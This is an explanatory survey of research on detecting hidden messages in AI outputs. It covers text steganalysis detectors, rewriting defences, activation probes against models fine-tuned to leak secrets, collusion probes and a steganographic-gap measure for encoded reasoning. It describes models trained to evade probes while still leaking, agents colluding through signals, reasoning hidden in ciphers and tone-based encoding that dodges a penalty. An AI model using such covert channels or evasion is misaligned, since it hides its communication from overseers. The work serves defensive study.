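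AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a random stegotext a higher score than a random clean text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the stegotext scores higher in three of the four pairs of a stegotext and a clean text, so the AUROC is 0.75. A warden still has to pick one threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC can miss many messages at a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms rare.

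### From recurrent networks to large models

The first neural detectors in the survey, from 2019, used fairly small networks. A recurrent network processes a text word by word and can detect a word that is unlikely given everything before it. A convolutional network processes a few neighbouring words at a time, so it is well suited to finding odd phrases. Wang and colleagues found that detectors combining the two generally did better than either alone.

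Many later detectors use BERT, a Google model that learned about language by predicting missing words in a large amount of text. Developers can train only a small classifier on BERT's representations, or adjust BERT as well. These detectors are usually more accurate than earlier ones but slower. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, one took about 54 seconds to do a job that took a recurrent detector 1.2 seconds.

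*Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* introduces one of the survey's five detectors that use a large language model, and compares that detector with older types on two hiding schemes. VAE-Stega, from 2021, generates text with a small neural network, while the newer LLsM uses a large language model. Each range below covers six sets of texts, and guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Accuracy on VAE-Stega | Accuracy on LLsM |
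|---|---|---|
| Simple network (2019) | 53–74% | 51–60% |
| Recurrent and convolutional network (2019) | 59–94% | 61–69% |
| Three BERT-based detectors | 74–98% | 64–74% |
| Llama detector from *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* | 78–97% | 64–74% |
| Llama detector from *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* | 92–99% | 69–84% |

Detection errors depended more on the hiding scheme than on the detector. The best detector misclassified at most 8% of the VAE-Stega texts in any set, but 16% to 31% of the LLsM texts.

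A larger model also doesn't guarantee better detection. Both Llama detectors use models with about seven billion parameters, yet the earlier one did no better than BERT on the LLsM texts. The later detector's paper suggests that too few of the earlier one's parameters were trained. In that paper's tests, training eight times as many parameters raised accuracy from 58% to 67% on a mixture of LLsM texts.

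Large language models detect hidden messages poorly unless they are trained for the task. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, an ordinary Llama model flagged 96% of the tweets with hidden messages in one set, but its overall accuracy was 50% because it also flagged nearly all the clean ones. ChatGPT, with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, scored between 49% and 70% on nine sets of texts. After fine-tuning, Llama scored between 78% and 91% on the same sets.

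Hiding more bits per word can make a text easier or harder to detect, depending on the scheme. Wang and colleagues report results for a recurrent detector on film reviews. As the number of hidden bits per word rose from one to three, the detector's accuracy rose from 91% to 97% against the 2017 scheme by Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki, but fell from 95% to 92% against a 2019 scheme. The 2017 scheme divides the vocabulary into groups and uses the message to choose a group, so more bits leave fewer natural words to choose from. The 2019 scheme picks from a short list of the likeliest words. Hiding more bits requires a longer list, which probably makes the text less suspiciously predictable.

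### Unfamiliar topics and encoders

These scores come from tests on the same kinds of text the detectors were trained on. A change of topic or style can shift the scores a detector gives all texts, including clean ones, so a threshold that suits film reviews may be wrong for tweets.

*Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* gives a rough idea of how much accuracy drops on unfamiliar text. The Llama detector trained on news sentences was right about 88% to 90% of the time on other news sentences, while a version trained on film reviews and tweets was right 77% to 82% of the time on news. The two versions also differed in the amount and mixture of their training data, so unfamiliar text may not explain the whole gap.

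The rate of false alarms varied even more. The version trained on film reviews and tweets wrongly flagged 3% of clean texts in one collection of film reviews, 12% of news sentences and 22.5% of sentences in a collection called Commonsense. On Commonsense, a warden who had measured the rate on those film reviews would get about seven times as many false alarms as he expected.

Detection is also less accurate on short texts. The fine-tuned Llama and a similar model were right less than 80% of the time on sentences of under ten tokens, and one of the clean tweets they wrongly flagged was the single word "Yay". They were right at least 90% of the time on sentences of over 20 tokens and made no errors on those of over 70.

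Some detectors are designed to cope with unfamiliar text. In *REED*, Lei, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested two, SANet and CADA. They trained each detector on tweets, film reviews or news and tested it on one of the other two. The hiding method stayed the same, and the detectors could use unlabelled examples of the new kind of text. The table shows the average accuracy over the six combinations of training and test text, with and without the researchers' proposed correction.

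| Hiding method | SANet | SANet, corrected | CADA | CADA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 72.7% | 73.4% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Huffman coding | 73.1% | 72.3% | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| Adaptive dynamic grouping | 61.0% | 66.9% | 53.2% | 65.8% |
| Meteor | 74.8% | 75.1% | 66.2% | 73.0% |
| Minimum entropy coupling | 65.0% | 67.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% |

Without the correction, the averages range from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 75%. Results also depend on which kinds of text the detector moves between. Against arithmetic coding, SANet scored 82% when it moved from film reviews to news but only 60% when it moved from news to tweets.

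The correction assumes that a new topic moves all representations by roughly the same amount in the same direction. Lei and colleagues average the representations of 1,000 texts from the old source and 1,000 from the new one. They subtract the difference between the two averages from each new representation before classifying it.

This may work less well outside the laboratory. In these tests, half of the texts from each source carried a message. In real traffic, nearly all texts would be clean, which alone would shift the average. Subtracting that shift could push ordinary clean texts close to the boundary with stegotexts and cause many false alarms.

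Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-label Based Domain Adaptation for Zero-Shot Text Steganalysis*, retrain a detector on the labels it assigns to texts from the new source. They start with its most confident labels and gradually add less certain ones. This removes the need for human labels, but any confident mistakes become training data.

Changing the hiding method seems to affect detection less than changing the topic, at least between similar methods. The Llama detector trained on film reviews and tweets was 92% accurate against adaptive dynamic grouping on film reviews, even though its training data included no examples of that method.

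The detector even scored 85% against Discop, which preserves a model's token probabilities and so should be undetectable. It had probably learned to recognise GPT-2's writing rather than hidden messages, because GPT-2 wrote the stegotexts and people wrote the clean texts. It flagged 76% of the Discop texts and 5% of the human ones. If the software implemented Discop correctly, the detector would also flag about 76% of GPT-2 texts with no hidden message.

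### A test with clean answers from the same models

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, avoided this problem by taking the clean texts and the stegotexts from the same models. They collected 160 clean answers from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on five conversational and five technical topics. The answers were about 64 or 256 tokens long. They then tried to make three versions of each answer with a hidden message:

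- **Token ranks.** At each step, a secret rule divides the model's eight likeliest tokens into two groups, and the next bit decides which group to use. This hides one bit per token.
- **Synonyms.** A few words give way to near-equivalents from a shared list. This hid one to four bits per answer.
- **Invisible characters.** These hid eight bits per answer.

All three methods worked for 104 of the answers, so the main test used 104 clean answers and 312 stegotexts. Most of the other answers contained no word with a usable synonym.

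The detector combines 17 features. Ten, including perplexity, measure how predictable the answer is to two other small models, and five measure how much those models disagree. The last two measure how well the answer fits the question and how closely its meaning matches that of a paraphrase. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, turns the features into a score. A separate scanner flags any suspicious invisible character. This main test always used a topic that was missing from the detector's training data.

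They also measured what happened to the messages afterwards. Another small model, Gemma 2 2B, rewrote any answer the detector flagged, and a program removed any invisible characters the scanner found. The researchers tried a strict threshold, chosen to flag about 1% of clean answers, and a looser one, chosen to balance missed messages against false alarms. For comparison, they also treated every text regardless of its score. The counts in each column of the table are out of 104.

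| | Token ranks | Synonyms | Invisible characters | Clean answers altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's AUROC | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | not applicable |
| Messages stopped, every text treated | 104 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Messages stopped, loose threshold | 104 | 72 | 104 | 35 |
| Messages stopped, strict threshold | 51 | 1 | 104 | 1 |

Rewriting destroyed nearly every message it was applied to, so the detector was the weak part of the defence. At the strict threshold, the detector missed 103 of the 104 synonym messages, which were therefore never rewritten, so a better rewriter would not have stopped them.

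The detector's overall AUROC of 0.90 is the average of its scores on the three channels (0.99, 0.73 and 1.00), because the test contained equal numbers of each. It doesn't describe performance on any single channel. If all the messages had used synonyms, the overall figure would have been 0.73.

Even a score of 0.99 did not guarantee good protection, because at the strict threshold the detector caught only about half of the token-rank messages. The encoder was also crude, and one of its texts contained "pro Crastination" and "schedulING", which a human reader would notice too. None of the three methods preserves the model's probabilities, so the results give no reason to expect the detector to work against the best schemes with security proofs.

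The synonym texts were harder to detect because so little had changed. One differed from the clean answer only in using "important" instead of "crucial", which carried a single bit. The low payload limits the damage somewhat, since a 128-bit key would take at least 32 synonym texts, but a short signal such as a yes or no needs only one.

Dimgba and Williams call this small study a pilot. The models that wrote the answers had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models now in use. The encoders were fixed, and the main test covered only answers that could carry all three kinds of message.

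In a smaller experiment, Dimgba and Williams let a simulated attacker choose between token ranks and synonyms after each failure. The receiver recovered about twice as many bits, but the gain came from only six or seven of the 48 answers. The researchers made 27 comparisons for each outcome, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The detector was also less independent than in the main test, because nine of its ten models had seen each clean answer in training. The result is a reason to test defences against attackers who adapt, but it is weak evidence about how much attackers would gain from adapting.

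### Why most alarms would be false

Three quarters of the texts in the main test carried a message, but in ordinary traffic the share would presumably be tiny.

Suppose one response in 10,000 carries a message, so that a million responses contain 100 messages. At the strict threshold, the detector caught half of the messages and wrongly flagged 0.96% of clean answers. At those rates, it would raise about 50 true alarms and 9,600 false ones, so only about one alarm in 190 would be real. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 800 hours, and without the secret rule the reviewer might be unable to confirm any.

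The count of 50 true alarms is based on equal numbers of messages in each channel, and most of those alarms come from invisible characters. If all 100 messages used synonyms, the detector would catch about one.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one clean text in 20,000, without the detector missing more messages. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, developers would need, by a common rule of thumb, to run the detector on about 60,000 clean texts without a single false alarm. Dimgba and Williams used 104 clean texts, and their 0.96% false positive rate comes from one false alarm. With so little data, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 5%, so a million responses could produce between about 240 and more than 50,000 false alarms.

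Computer security has long faced this problem. Dimgba and Williams cite a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on how the rarity of attacks makes network intrusion alarms less useful.

A warden can do much better by judging senders instead of single texts. Suppose one sender in 10,000 hides a message in every response, and the detector has a 50% chance of catching each one. The warden reads ten responses from each sender and investigates anyone with at least three alarms. If the detector's errors are independent, he will investigate about 95% of the senders who hide messages and about 0.01% of the others. Among a million senders, he will investigate roughly 95 who hide messages and 100 who don't.

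Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because an innocent sender who always writes about the same unusual topic might trigger the detector repeatedly. Pooling also cannot help when the detector flags stegotexts no more often than clean texts, as happened with synonyms at the strict threshold.

### Rewriting and removing characters

Network security uses a defence similar to rewriting, called normalisation, in which a program standardises parts of the traffic that could carry hidden data.

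In an early study of language models, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested paraphrasing as a defence against encoded reasoning. Dimgba and Williams report that paraphrasing substantially restricted the hidden communication in the settings tested. But some codes survive paraphrasing, just as some watermarks remain detectable in paraphrased text if there is enough of it.

Rewriting the text and removing invisible characters work against different kinds of hidden message. Rewriting destroys codes that depend on particular words or tokens, because the receiver can no longer find them. In the StegoGuard test, removing invisible characters stopped every message hidden in those characters but none of the messages hidden in token ranks or synonyms, because it leaves the words unchanged.

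Character removal takes little computation and usually leaves the visible text unchanged in plain English, but a blanket rule can damage text in other languages. For example, standard Persian spelling uses one of the characters in the test, the zero-width non-joiner, to control how letters connect. A related character joins several emoji into one. Dimgba and Williams recommend testing removal rules on legitimate formatting and multilingual text before using them.

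It is also harder to prove that a rewrite destroyed a hidden message than to prove that it didn't. After rewriting, the receiver's program sometimes still produced part of a token-rank message, but only about 50% to 54% of those bits were right, close to what guessing would give. This suggests that little or nothing survived, but a different receiver or a code with error correction might recover more.

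Dimgba and Williams also tried making the rewrites random, since an unpredictable warden might be harder to plan around, but this gave no clear benefit. Messages hidden in synonym choices survived ten of 312 random rewrites and one of 104 ordinary ones.

The main drawback of rewriting is that it can change the meaning of text that has no hidden message. One rewrite in the study turned advice to balance academic work and personal life into advice to take breaks, and added an opening about feeling overwhelmed. That is harmless in a paragraph about time management, but a similar change to a contract or the dose of a medicine could matter a great deal.

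Average scores can hide how much rewriting changes clean answers. In the smaller experiment, the detector wrongly flagged 16 of the 48 clean answers, which were then rewritten. Similarity in meaning between the original and final answers averaged 0.987 across all 48, where 1 means identical, but that average includes the 32 answers that weren't changed. The 16 rewritten answers averaged 0.96, and the lowest scored 0.92. These scores don't show whether every fact survived or whether computer code still ran. They also aren't an independent check, because they came from the same model that did the rewriting.

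Whether to rewrite every response depends on how common hidden messages are and how much exact wording matters. The next table applies the StegoGuard results to a million responses, 100 of which contain a message hidden in the choice of synonyms.

| Policy | Messages stopped | Clean responses altered | Clean responses altered per message stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | 99 | 999,900 | about 10,100 |
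| Rewrite above the loose threshold | 69 | about 336,500 | about 4,900 |
| Rewrite above the strict threshold | 1 | about 9,600 | about 10,000 |

Against synonyms, the strict detector was no better than rewriting a random 1% of the responses. The loose detector was about twice as good as choosing at random.

Moving from the loose threshold to rewriting everything stops 30 more messages but alters about 663,000 more clean responses. That is worthwhile only if stopping one message justifies altering about 22,000 clean responses. If one response in 100 carried a message, it would be about 220 clean responses per message stopped.

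Rewriting everything therefore makes the most sense when a single leak would be very serious, when the detector is poor, or when only the general meaning matters. Summaries that one agent passes to another might qualify. For code, quotations and exact instructions, a warden would do better to remove invisible characters everywhere and rewrite selectively, if at all. He should keep the original texts in either case, because rewriting destroys the evidence that someone was sending hidden messages.

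## Detecting hidden messages from a model's internal activity

Someone who can run the model themselves can look for a hidden message in the numbers it computes while writing, as well as in its text. Researchers have mostly tested this on models altered to leak secrets. The message often leaves clear traces inside such models, but an attacker who expects the inspection can make those traces much harder to find.

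### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes it to the next layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last layer's list to score each possible next token.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose each list has only two numbers. In two examples where the model is hiding a 1, the lists are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1). In two where it is hiding a 0, they are (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 0.7 and 0.6 when the model is hiding a 1, and −0.2 and 0 when it is hiding a 0, so a threshold of 0.3 separates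 them.

Researchers use a simple linear probe because it succeeds only if the model already represents the information in an easily readable form. A more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself.

### A downloaded model that leaks secrets

The summary of *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* on its conference's website describes a bank or hospital that doesn't want to send private data to an outside company, so it downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, isolated from the internet. If someone has fine-tuned the model to leak private data, isolation doesn't help, because the answers that the organization makes public contain the secrets.

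In 2025, Meier and colleagues altered models to transmit 32-bit secrets, which they did with 87% accuracy, or over 97% when the receiver took a majority vote of three answers. In this scheme and the later one in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, the model learns to pick each token from one of two groups, depending on the next bit of the secret.

The leak works only if the attacker sees the model's answer and the prompt contains the secret in a form the model has learned to recognise. The tests used secrets of only four letters.

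Checking the model's answers for unusual statistics may not reveal the leak, because harmless fine-tuning, such as for customer service, also changes how a model writes. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas report in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that perplexity and KL divergence from the original model both rose in their altered models, but stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning. The warden in the earlier four-token example could detect a small divergence because he knew exactly what clean text looked like, but the bank doesn't know how a harmlessly fine-tuned version of its model would write.

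The three researchers also calculated that a model could hide ten bits in a token with a divergence of only about 0.026 nats. This figure makes the defender's position look worse than it is. Hiding ten bits requires 1,024 groups of tokens, and the calculation assumes that the required group always contains the model's second most likely token. That would happen about once in 1,024 tokens, so the real divergence would usually be much larger. The argument is more convincing for the one bit per token that their models hid.

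### What the probes found

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas tested probes on altered versions of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. They attached 1,000 different four-letter secrets to simple instructions, such as a request for a short story. These instructions were unlike the prompts used to train the models. They recorded each model's activations at four layers as it wrote 32 tokens, then trained the probes on 800 of the examples and tested them on the other 200.

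They then repeated the procedure with the base model, which had not been altered. This comparison is essential because the secret is in the prompt, so even the base model's activations may contain some trace of it.

One kind of probe predicted the hidden bits and required knowledge of the code. At the last layer, it was right 95% to 100% of the time on the altered models and about 60% of the time on the base models, compared with 50% for guessing. This gap appeared mostly in the later layers and was absent for one of the four codes.

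The researchers report "up to 33% higher accuracy" without saying whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. Their other figures fit percentage points. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 67% to 99%, which is 32 points but a relative increase of 48%.

The other kind of probe did not require the code. It was meant to reconstruct the secret's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the secret's letters. The researchers scored it by cosine similarity, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. In one altered Llama model the score was 0.51, compared with 0.18 for the base model. The difference was less clear for versions of Ministral in which the researchers had retrained all the weights.

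Models trained only to leak lost an average of 9 to 33 points on standard tests of knowledge and common sense, which might have alerted their users. Adding ordinary training examples reduced the drop to between 3 and 12 points for most models, but the traces remained. The bit probe was right at least 96% of the time on 15 of these 16 models, and the embedding probe scored higher on all 16 than on the base model.

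### What a defender needs, and what an alarm means

To use these probes, a defender needs the model's weights, which a customer of a hosted service normally doesn't have. The defender also needs the original model for comparison, and a good guess at what the altered one leaks, because the made-up secrets planted in the test have to be of the right kind. For example, a test with four-letter passwords might miss a model that leaks account numbers. In the study, the planted secrets had the same labels as in training, such as "secret:", which a real defender would also have to guess.

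An alarm means that the secret is easier to read from this model's activations than from the original model's. It doesn't identify any particular answer as a stegotext or prove that an attacker could recover anything from the text. In a control experiment, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could work out the secret from the answers. The embedding probe still scored higher than on the base model, except with the fully retrained Ministral. The bit probe succeeded in only three of eight cases. A defender can therefore find traces of a leak without breaking the code, but can also get an alarm when no usable leak exists.

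Harmless fine-tuning might have a similar effect. For example, training a model to copy customers' reference numbers into letters would presumably also make those numbers easier to read from its activations. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas compared altered models only with their originals, so the comparison does not show how often the probes would raise false alarms on harmlessly fine-tuned models, which many organizations use.

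### Attackers who prepare for probes

In June 2026 Westphal and four colleagues published a follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me*. They used five open models with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters and added a small neural network that can find more complicated patterns than a linear probe. They set the thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on the unaltered models, and flagged a model only if its score was outside the normal range at every layer they examined.

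They then trained the altered models further so that the linear probe would fail. The table shows how many of the five each probe detected.

| Models and test prompts | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Altered models, varied prompts | 4 | 4 |
| Models also trained to evade the linear probe, varied prompts | 0 | 0 |
| The same evasive models, near-identical prompts | 5 | 5 |

The two probes missed different models in the first test, so together they caught all five. In the second test, the neural network also failed, although the models had trained only against linear probes. The evasive models still transmitted the whole secret in 58% to 79% of attempts.

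Detection worked again when the researchers replaced varied prompts with ones that all followed the pattern "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", changing only the words in brackets. They had proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a model can keep the secret both usable and hard to read only by mixing it with incidental differences in wording. Prompts with almost no such differences should therefore make the secret readable again, and they did in all five models.

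This result is promising because it came from a theory of how the evasion works rather than trial and error with prompts. But the models had not trained against the new prompts, so an attacker who expected them might do better. The alarm rule also made evasion easier than necessary, since a model could avoid detection by looking normal at just one layer. A defender who investigated any abnormal layer might catch more models but also raise more false alarms.

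The 5% false positive rate applies to unaltered models, so the follow-up doesn't show how often the probes would wrongly flag harmlessly fine-tuned models either. It concludes that probes can expose covert behaviour but are not a complete defence against models that adapt to them.

### Probes for collusion between agents

Probes might also help detect when several agents secretly work together. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simulated committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They scored each agent and combined the scores in several ways to judge the whole group. They then applied the same probes to blackjack games in which colluding players used public signals to share information about the cards.

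The best way of combining scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open models, but no single way was best across all the tasks and models, and a warden would have to choose one in advance. Without examples, language models that read only the transcripts could not separate the colluding games from the honest ones. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

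The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents began colluding without instructions. Text alone would be little help in these settings, since in one of them the agents openly mentioned their coordination in just two of 229 colluding episodes.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) casts doubt on what these probes detect. Mohsin and Rahman point out that every colluder in the earlier tests had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the instruction. They therefore added agents that received the instruction and refused to follow it. A probe built by the method of Rose and colleagues could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another published type of detector flagged 88% of the colluders but also 85% of the refusers.

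Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its innocent examples. The probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. Their new tests used committees and code reviews rather than blackjack, but the same weakness could explain much of the near-perfect blackjack score.

The agents' internal activity does seem to contain some information about their decisions. When agents with identical prompts could choose whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts before the group voted. That is too low to rely on, but the best text-based method the researchers could build, which tracked every agent's public position, caught only 5%.

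Mohsin and Rahman also used fine-tuning, rather than a prompt, to give some agents the goal of colluding. The probes distinguished these agents from agents fine-tuned to behave honestly, with an AUROC of 0.995. The work on leaked secrets lacks this kind of control, which compares two kinds of fine-tuned model. However, the probes may have detected some other trace of the training examples, and these tests concerned a goal rather than a payload hidden in the text.

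### Translating internal activity into words

A probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed at Anthropic. One model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second model reconstructs the activations from that description. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

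Anthropic used this tool when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. The tool's descriptions might also reveal a secret or a code that a defender had not thought to look for, although the published examples concern other kinds of unspoken reasoning.

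The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In principle, though, the two models could develop a private code, because the second model only has to reconstruct the numbers. A defender should therefore check a description by other means before relying on it.

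Developers already use internal activity to monitor their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. Later layers include a reviewing model, an investigating agent and, finally, a human response. The system is meant to catch misaligned and unauthorised behaviour in general, so OpenAI's use of it is not evidence that it can find hidden messages.

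Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has also turned towards monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that monitoring has become more urgent as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

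## Detecting a hidden message by its effect on the reader

Text detectors and activation probes both need clean examples, meaning text without hidden messages, for comparison. Nobody can be sure of having clean examples of a model's written reasoning, because identifying them would require a working detector. Anwar and colleagues add that ordinary reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods, so clean reasoning from one model may be a poor baseline for another.

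Researchers have often asked a second model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. This check can miss a good code, which looks like normal text. It can also flag odd wording that is a harmless by-product of training, which is one possible explanation for o3's strange vocabulary.

Anwar and colleagues propose an alternative based on the reason for hiding a message. Simmons's prisoners hid messages so they could escape, and a model that encoded its reasoning would presumably do so to get better answers without its overseers seeing how. A hidden message is worth sending only if it helps someone who can read it. So if a text helps a reader who knows the code more than it helps an equally able reader who doesn't, it probably contains something that only the first reader can use. This reasoning holds even for a perfectly secure scheme, because it doesn't depend on the text looking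 unusual.

### Measuring how much a text helps

An encrypted file contains the same facts as the original, but they are no use to anyone without the key. Usable information is a measure of what a particular reader can do with a text. To estimate it, a tester gives the reader a set of tasks twice, once with the text and once without, and subtracts:

I = average score with the text − average score without it

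The score can be anything the tester cares about, such as the share of correct answers. A French text might have a lot of usable information for a French speaker and none for someone who reads only English. Both scores are formally defined as the best that any reader of the given kind could achieve, but in practice the tester prompts a model and uses the scores it gets. Anwar and colleagues normally make the model answer at once, so that it can't substitute its own reasoning for the text.

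They call the reader who knows the code the receiver, and the trusted reader who doesn't the sentinel. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains, and the normalised gap expresses that difference as a share of the receiver's gain:

steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

A normalised gap of 0 means that the text helps both readers equally. A gap of 1 means that it helps only the receiver.

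One of their experiments reuses the coin-flip task from the study of penalised strings in reasoning. They trained one model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails in its reasoning, and another to use either "Sun" or "East" for heads and either "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading its own reasoning raised the four-codeword model's accuracy by 0.52 (52 percentage points). Reading that same reasoning raised the two-codeword model's accuracy by 0.37. The gap is 0.15, and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52, or 0.29, which means the two-codeword model gained 29% less from the text.

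| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |

When the receiver and the sentinel were the same model, the gap was close to zero, as it should be. In each of the last two rows, the sentinel lacks two of the receiver's codewords, yet the gaps are very different. The number of codewords a sentinel lacks is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will miss.

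These gaps may not be due entirely to the code. The model with no codewords gained only 0.35 from its own plain reasoning, which suggests it was also weaker at writing or using such reasoning.

### Tests with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues thought current models were not yet good enough at hiding reasoning to test the measure on, so they simulated most of the hidden reasoning. In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, wrote ordinary reasoning for school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and coin flips. The researchers then enciphered some of the words with ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They gave the enciphered version to the sentinel, a copy of the same model, and gave the original to the receiver. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were enciphered to 1 when all of them were.

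This is a useful check that the measure responds to the strength of a code. It provides little evidence about whether the measure would detect real codes, because the researchers hid the messages themselves and their enciphered text was conspicuous.

Another test was closer to a model hiding its own reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 examples to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. It had to write a program that misbehaved on one secret input, and the readers had to recover that input from its reasoning. GPT-4.1's advantage over every sentinel grew with the number of training examples.

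The gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may be able to read part of the cipher, or that the newer models have stricter guardrails. If guardrails are the reason, the test counted some refusals as failures to read.

In two further experiments, the researchers tried to close the gap by helping the sentinel. In one, they let it analyze the "Sun" and "Moon" reasoning before answering, and extended the analysis by adding the word "Wait" to its notes. The longer the analysis, the smaller the gap became, and the more often the sentinel worked out what the codewords meant. A defender can apparently break a simple code by using more computing time. A large gap may therefore mean only that the sentinel answered too quickly.

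In the other experiment, the researchers trained a small model to rewrite the four-codeword reasoning. Rewriting normally defends against hidden messages by destroying them, but this model was rewarded for narrowing the gap without changing the receiver's answer. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the sentinel, while a second rewriter, trained only to preserve the answer and do well on the task, did not. The first had in effect learned to translate the code, which is more useful to an investigator than erasing it, but training it required a receiver that could already read the code.

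### Information carried openly by tone

The loan test is based on a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A model summarises a loan application and then decides whether to approve it from the summary alone. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant accepted, but the training penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. Its decisions matched the data about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a rule based on income and expenses.

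Anwar and colleagues used the trained model as the receiver and the original model as the sentinel. Given the summary, both models predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. Any capable reader can pick up on tone, and information that everyone can read isn't steganography under this definition. A human reviewer who read a few summaries might still miss the pattern, so a gap of zero doesn't mean a text is honest.

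Farquhar and colleagues trained their model for much longer, and it eventually moved from tone to a private code that it could use better than the original model could. Anwar and colleagues reproduced only the earlier stage, so they did not test their measure on the private code, which is the most interesting case for it.

The loan test also shows a weakness in the normalised gap, which was −1.00 even though the two readers were equally accurate with the summary. The summary raised the receiver's accuracy by 11 points and the sentinel's by about 22, because the sentinel was less accurate without it.

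A false alarm can also occur when the readers differ in accuracy before they see the text. Suppose a plain English text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90%, while a more capable sentinel scores 90% with or without it. The sentinel gains nothing, so the normalised gap is 1, although nothing is hidden. The readers therefore need to be of similar ability, and a tester should report their scores as well as the gap.

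### Conditions for using the measure

Anwar and colleagues give three conditions for using their approach:

- **The text can be replayed.** The tester must be able to capture it and show it separately to both readers.
- **The readers' decisions can be tested safely.** If the text might lead a reader to delete files or send money, the tester needs a closed environment in which those actions have no real consequences.
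- **The effects show soon.** A receiver who stores the information and acts on it after the test will appear to have gained nothing.

Written reasoning usually meets all three conditions. A developer can store it, give it to any model and see the answer within minutes. Seeing the effect quickly is harder with agents that work for days, because a note an agent leaves on Monday may make no difference until Friday.

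In practice, the text must also help the receiver. The normalised gap divides by I_rec, so it is undefined when I_rec is zero and unstable when I_rec is very small. Anwar and colleagues chose tasks on which written reasoning makes a large difference. Such tasks will become harder to find as models solve harder problems without writing anything down.

Detecting a small gap also takes a lot of data, because the calculation combines four measured scores. If each score is about 80% and comes from 1,000 questions, its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, so hidden reasoning that improved accuracy by three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

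### Choosing the task and the sentinel

The result depends on what the tester asks the readers to do. Anwar and colleagues added remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" to some of the reasoning and enciphered it with ROT13, which changes letters but leaves numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the readers had to give the answer to the original problem. But when they had to say whether the reasoning contained one of the added remarks, the gap rose sharply as more words were enciphered.

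A tester who asks the wrong question can miss a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues recommend using a set of tasks based on known threats, much as security testers try a list of known attacks. They also suggest that future versions of the test might avoid specifying a threat, for example by asking readers to fill in missing parts of the reasoning.

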